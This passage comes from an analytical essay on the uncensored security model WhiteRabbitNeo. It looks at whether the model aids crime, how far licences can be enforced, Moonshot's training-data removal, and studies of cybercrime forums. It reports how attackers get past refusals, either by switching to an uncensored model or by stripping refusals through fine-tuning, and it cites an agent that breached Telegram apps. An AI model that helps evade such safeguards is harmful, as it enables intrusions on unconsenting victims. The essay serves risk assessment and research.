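An exploit in a public toolkit is fixed code for a particular flaw, so defenders can read it, patch the flaw and configure their security software to detect the code. A model writes new code on request, which leaves defenders without a fixed set of exploits to study. It may write the code differently each time, and can in principle adapt it to a program that no toolkit covers. It will also explain each step to a beginner and help when something goes wrong.

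All of this would make a model more dangerous than a toolkit if its code worked. WhiteRabbitNeo's code didn't work in Forescout's tests, whereas other people have usually already tried a toolkit's exploits. In 2025 a novice attacker would probably have done better with Metasploit. The comparison with toolkits is therefore reassuring mostly because WhiteRabbitNeo was weak, and it would be a poor guide to the risk from an open model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber.

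Manoske said another difference is that WhiteRabbitNeo also proposes a fix. The fix saves a defender time, but an attacker can ignore it and use the exploit.

SecurityWeek asked three outside experts about version 2.5. Jason Soroko of Sectigo called it an important asset because thinking like an adversary is difficult. Mayuresh Dani of Qualys expected it to be a formidable resource for both attacking and defending teams and liked that it was open source, but advised users to check everything it produced. Amit Zimerman of Oasis Security welcomed the use of AI for offensive testing, but warned that such tools could fall into the wrong hands and wanted organisations to adopt strict governance and ethical guidelines.

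All three worked for security companies, and none reported testing how well the model carries out attacks. Their comments are good evidence that part of the industry was open to the idea. Zimerman's remedy would also affect only organisations willing to follow guidelines, which were never the main worry.

### What the makers can enforce

The first licence's ban on military use is odd for a security tool, because it excludes an army's red team, which has a lawful reason to use the model. The ban on unlawful use is unlikely to stop a criminal who is already willing to break computer misuse law.

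Licence terms offer some protection because a company with lawyers will usually respect them. The terms would also give the makers grounds to act against a business that openly sold a hacking service based on the model.

The disclaimer mainly protects the model's creators, since it makes users solely responsible and requires them to indemnify the creators. A court might not enforce it against an anonymous downloader, whom the creators would first have to find. Someone whose system a user attacks never agreed to the terms and gets nothing from them.

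A company that hosts its model can log requests, block accounts and add new filters. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, points out that a developer loses much of this control once the weights have spread. Hossain and colleagues likewise note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce protections against later fine-tuning.

Only one of the claimed safeguards would still apply after someone downloads the weights. Manoske told SecurityWeek that WhiteRabbitNeo's exploit code is meant to be easy for security software to recognise "by being difficult to obfuscate", meaning hard to rewrite so that it looks different but does the same thing. He added that genuine testers don't need to obfuscate their code.

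The claim is doubtful, because exploit code is text, and once users have it they can alter it with another program or model. The model could still write in recognisable patterns, or refuse to disguise code itself, although refusing would fit badly with a model marketed as not refusing. The article reports no test, and Kindo doesn't repeat the claim on the Deep Hat page. Researchers could test it by running security software on the model's exploits before and after disguising them, and comparing the results with those for other models' exploits.

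The remark about genuine testers isn't quite right either, because a red team often has to find out whether its employer would notice a real intruder, and real intruders disguise their code. Kindo advertises Deep Hat for "adversary emulation", which means imitating such attackers as closely as possible.

### Limiting what the model learns

A developer that can't control a model after release can still decide what the model learns beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI announced the model in October 2026 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), and TechNode confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

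*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities kept rising during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

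Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each one, the model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released version still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier rightly calls the reduction modest. Its small size also suggests that much of the ability comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for everyone else.

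Like WhiteRabbitNeo's makers, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. But it also says its open weights shouldn't "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its account, K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a more careful form of the argument that adversaries already have such tools, because it compares the new model with specific existing ones. WhiteRabbitNeo's makers could have made the same comparison, and their model would easily have met Moonshot's limit. Moonshot may also have had regulators in mind. China had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware, Baptista reported.

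Removing training data has one clear advantage over training a model to refuse. TamperBench shows that people can remove refusals and leave most of the model's abilities intact, but removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it never learned. Someone could still try to add that knowledge by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security examples, as Tissera did with much smaller models. Hossain and colleagues didn't test that kind of safeguard, so their results don't show how well it would resist fine-tuning. For now, the size of K3.1 Pro also provides some protection, since fine-tuning 2.8 trillion parameters takes far more hardware than a hobbyist has.

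## Have criminals used it, and did it matter?

People on cybercrime forums have asked for access to WhiteRabbitNeo, and some criminals have probably used it. But searches for the model's name turn up no break-in or malware linked to it. The attackers whose use of AI is best documented mostly relied on mainstream products. Secret use is quite possible, since someone who runs a model on their own computer may leave nothing for outsiders to find. Still, WhiteRabbitNeo probably didn't make much difference to crime.

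### The claim that it is popular

The most direct accusation came in 2025 from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which called WhiteRabbitNeo "popular among cybercriminals". Talos wrote that the model would "happily" produce offensive security tools and phishing emails, and published a sample of its output. Talos didn't say how many users the model had or describe any attack. The sample is evidence that the model would help criminals, but not that any had used it.

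Talos gave much more detail about FraudGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals on the dark web. Talos researchers negotiated with the seller for a login, but the login didn't work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a way around the login page, and Talos concluded there was no working product. It reported no comparable investigation of WhiteRabbitNeo's users. Talos may have seen evidence that it didn't publish, but outsiders can't check the claim.

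In the same article, Talos wrote that uncensored models are of limited practical use to criminals, because larger models generally give better results but need more computing power. It said this is partly why many criminals misuse mainstream models instead. WhiteRabbitNeo could still be popular among criminals who do use uncensored models. Hardware was less of an obstacle than for most models, since the 7B versions ran on a good laptop and the project's website offered free chat. Quality was a bigger problem, as the hosted service wrote no working exploit in Forescout's tests.

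### Counting uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the supply of uncensored models on Hugging Face. By June 2024 the site had more than 700,000 language models, too many to install and test one by one, so they classified models largely by which earlier models they were built from. An uncensored model fine-tuned on harmful examples probably remains uncensored, even if its developer doesn't say so.

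They first collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known open models. Then they built a network linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as censored, using developers' descriptions and tags and an outside directory. They trained a classifier on these examples to combine a model's description with information about related models and datasets in the network. On labelled models not used in training, the classifier was right almost 99% of the time. It marked 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

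About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, like those that TheBloke and ExAi made of WhiteRabbitNeo, so there are far fewer distinct models. The definition also covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. The most downloaded model on the list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with no special connection to crime.

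To check the classifications, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests, five of them about malware, to a sample of 106 models. The uncensored models answered 89% of the malware requests, compared with 30% for the censored ones. A reply counted as an answer if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated the malware replies for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.64 for the uncensored models and 2.26 for the censored ones.

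These results cover the whole group, with no separate score for WhiteRabbitNeo. They also measure willingness much better than skill, because the researchers didn't check whether the malware worked. The basic finding is still solid. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a separate study of 8,608 repositories, also found that modified models complied with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified ones, which complied 19.2% of the time on average.

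Lin and colleagues searched tags and descriptions for keywords and identified 413 models with offensive security functions. That is less than 4% of the total, and far fewer than the 3,446 for sexual and other adult role-play. They named WhiteRabbitNeo as one of the companies that had uploaded several series of hacking models. Some of the 413 are probably other people's copies of the same models rather than independent hacking projects.

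### Is its website a "malicious service"?

Lin and colleagues also looked for websites running these models. They started with 853 sites that advertised uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 used an uncensored open model, based on settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Ten of the 52 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They gave whiterabbitneo.com as an example and classified its offering as a malicious service.

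The researchers define a malicious service as the misuse of uncensored models to facilitate cybercrime, but in practice they judged the sites by their functions. The home pages of WhiteRabbitNeo and a similar service, OpenVoid AI, displayed sample questions such as "How to carry out DDoS attacks in Python". A DDoS attack overwhelms a website with traffic from many computers. The researchers did not trace an attack, a victim or a criminal user to whiterabbitneo.com.

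WhiteRabbitNeo's makers would call the same functions security testing. The project's launch page on Product Hunt lists "pen testing" (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and "malware crafting" side by side. Red teams sometimes write malware for their tests, so we can't tell from the website's functions whether its users were testers or criminals attacking people who hadn't agreed. By Lin and colleagues' standard, a chatbot that helped testers use Metasploit would probably count as malicious too.

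But the makers described only their intended users. They advertised the site to the public as free to use, and a criminal could ask it for malware as easily as a tester. Manoske's own term, "dual-use", describes the service better than "malicious", but it leaves open how much of the use was criminal.

### Interest on criminal forums

Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from the underground forums Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums. They searched for the names of uncensored models, then filtered the results and checked them by hand. Only 32 concerned such models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run an uncensored model at home. Forum users mentioned whiterabbitneo.com among other services, and the paper cites a 2024 Hack Forums thread that describes WhiteRabbitNeo as an "AI-Powered Cybersecurity Helper".

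Thirty-two is a small number, although the search would have missed private chats and posts that didn't name a model. A recommendation on a criminal forum shows that people who might want to misuse WhiteRabbitNeo had heard of it, but it isn't evidence of a crime.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a larger study, supports this. The researchers searched a collection of cybercrime forums, found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. Forum users often asked for free access to uncensored tools, and the researchers name WhiteRabbitNeo as one of those requested. This is better evidence for the word "popular" than Talos published, though it doesn't include a count for WhiteRabbitNeo.

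The requests are slightly odd, because anyone could download the early models and the website's chat was free for much of this period. Some of the people asking presumably didn't know how to run a model or hadn't searched much. If so, they were beginners, whom a hacking assistant might help most.

There is little sign that it helped them. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether uncensored tools were useful, and some users complained that the tools couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert guidance. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn to hack or to write working programs. Discussion of these tools declined after early 2024, as users turned mainly to getting mainstream models to cooperate. The researchers warn that people who use AI effectively may have little reason to post about it, but they would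 have expected more success stories if the gains were real, because forum users gain status by showing off methods that work.

The security company ReliaQuest found more enthusiasm for local models in its 2026 review, *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*. The review reports a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models, which users find more predictable and more private than the leading commercial models, though less capable. It names Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral as examples, but not WhiteRabbitNeo. The two studies agree that local models are weaker and differ mainly on how many criminals choose them anyway. Part of the difference may be timing, since Hughes and colleagues' main sample ends in 2025.

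Some AI tools sold as uncensored run on mainstream models. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced tools on hacking forums to models from xAI and Mistral. So a criminal who pays for a hacking AI may not be getting a specially trained model.

Forum talk is a poor measure of crime. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that many claims there about using AI remain unconfirmed. On the dark-web forum Dread, people discussed AI mostly in connection with acquiring tools and skills for fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted only eight events involving AI among more than 1,000 at the stages where people carry out a fraud and extract the money. That study covers fraud in general, not hacking, but it shows that interest in AI can far exceed its reported use.

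### What attackers' own records show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published much stronger evidence of how attackers use AI. It had collected prompt histories and other files that attackers accidentally exposed online, which showed what they had asked for and, in some cases, what they did with the answers. The files came from computers running products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers mostly used closed models.

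The criminals used AI to write malicious software, run their operations on a larger scale and look for vulnerabilities. The models did little to stop most of them. How much they achieved depended largely on their skill. Beginners could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to fix or improve them, while experts built sophisticated systems for breaking into computers.

In one case, an uncensored model clearly mattered. A Spanish-speaking attacker set up an AI agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. When the first model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The agent's reports describe real break-ins. In at least one, it copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

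Talos did not name the uncensored model. It could have been WhiteRabbitNeo or Deep Hat, but there is no particular reason to think so. The newest open version was a 7B model from 2025, and by 2026 an attacker could choose from much more capable open models without refusals. The case is still good evidence that refusals can get in an attacker's way. This attacker had spent a lot of time trying to get past the first model's refusals, and switching models solved the problem. But other attackers in the same collection got mainstream models to comply, so it is hard to tell whether the break-ins depended on an uncensored model.

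The way Talos obtained its evidence also makes mainstream products more likely to appear in it. Talos explains that cloud-based AI tools leave prompt logs on the user's computer, and the company providing the model may have its own records. A model run locally may leave no log, depending on the software, and doesn't need to send prompts to an outside company. The collection also includes only attackers careless enough to expose their files. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of all attackers use local models, and the true share could be well above the share in the logs.

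However, the forum study also found users turning to mainstream models, and it doesn't depend on prompt logs, so the pattern still has some support.

### Looking for a documented case

Searches for WhiteRabbitNeo turn up no named break-in or malware sample linked to the model. They could miss a prosecution that appears only in court records, or a case recorded under the name Deep Hat. They do turn up ransomware called White Rabbit, which is unrelated to the model. Security Affairs' *Is White Rabbit ransomware linked to FIN8 financially motivated group?* describes its use against an American bank in December 2021, two years before Tissera released WhiteRabbitNeo.

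The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such case exists. Investigators usually see the result of an attack, and malware doesn't record who or what wrote it. In an article on AI and malware, Cisco Talos said most of the benefits attackers get from generative AI are impossible to detect in the finished program. An attacker could also have used WhiteRabbitNeo to plan a break-in or write a phishing email, without putting any code the model wrote on the victim's computer.

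The provider of a hosted model can help investigators. After a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government systems, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Kindo could similarly investigate and ban users of its own service, if it keeps suitable records, but not people who run a downloaded copy.

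Researchers can observe a small part of this private use by scanning the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, the security research team SentinelLABS worked with the scanning company Censys to find computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. Over 293 days, they found about 175,000 in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. At least 201 of these had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore safety limits.

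The count of 201 is a minimum, because the researchers could count only instructions that were visible from outside. More importantly, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the scan would miss a criminal who ran a model on a laptop and left that setting unchanged. The scan also doesn't show what people use a model for, and a computer with uncensored instructions may belong to a hobbyist or a security tester.

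The lack of public cases is some evidence against heavy use. Police sometimes seize suspects' computers, where a model file of several gigabytes would be fairly easy to notice. Attackers also expose their own files, and forum users boast. If WhiteRabbitNeo had been central to many serious attacks over three years, at least one would probably have become public. Occasional use for a short script or a phishing email could easily have gone unnoticed, but criminals could get that kind of help from many other models.
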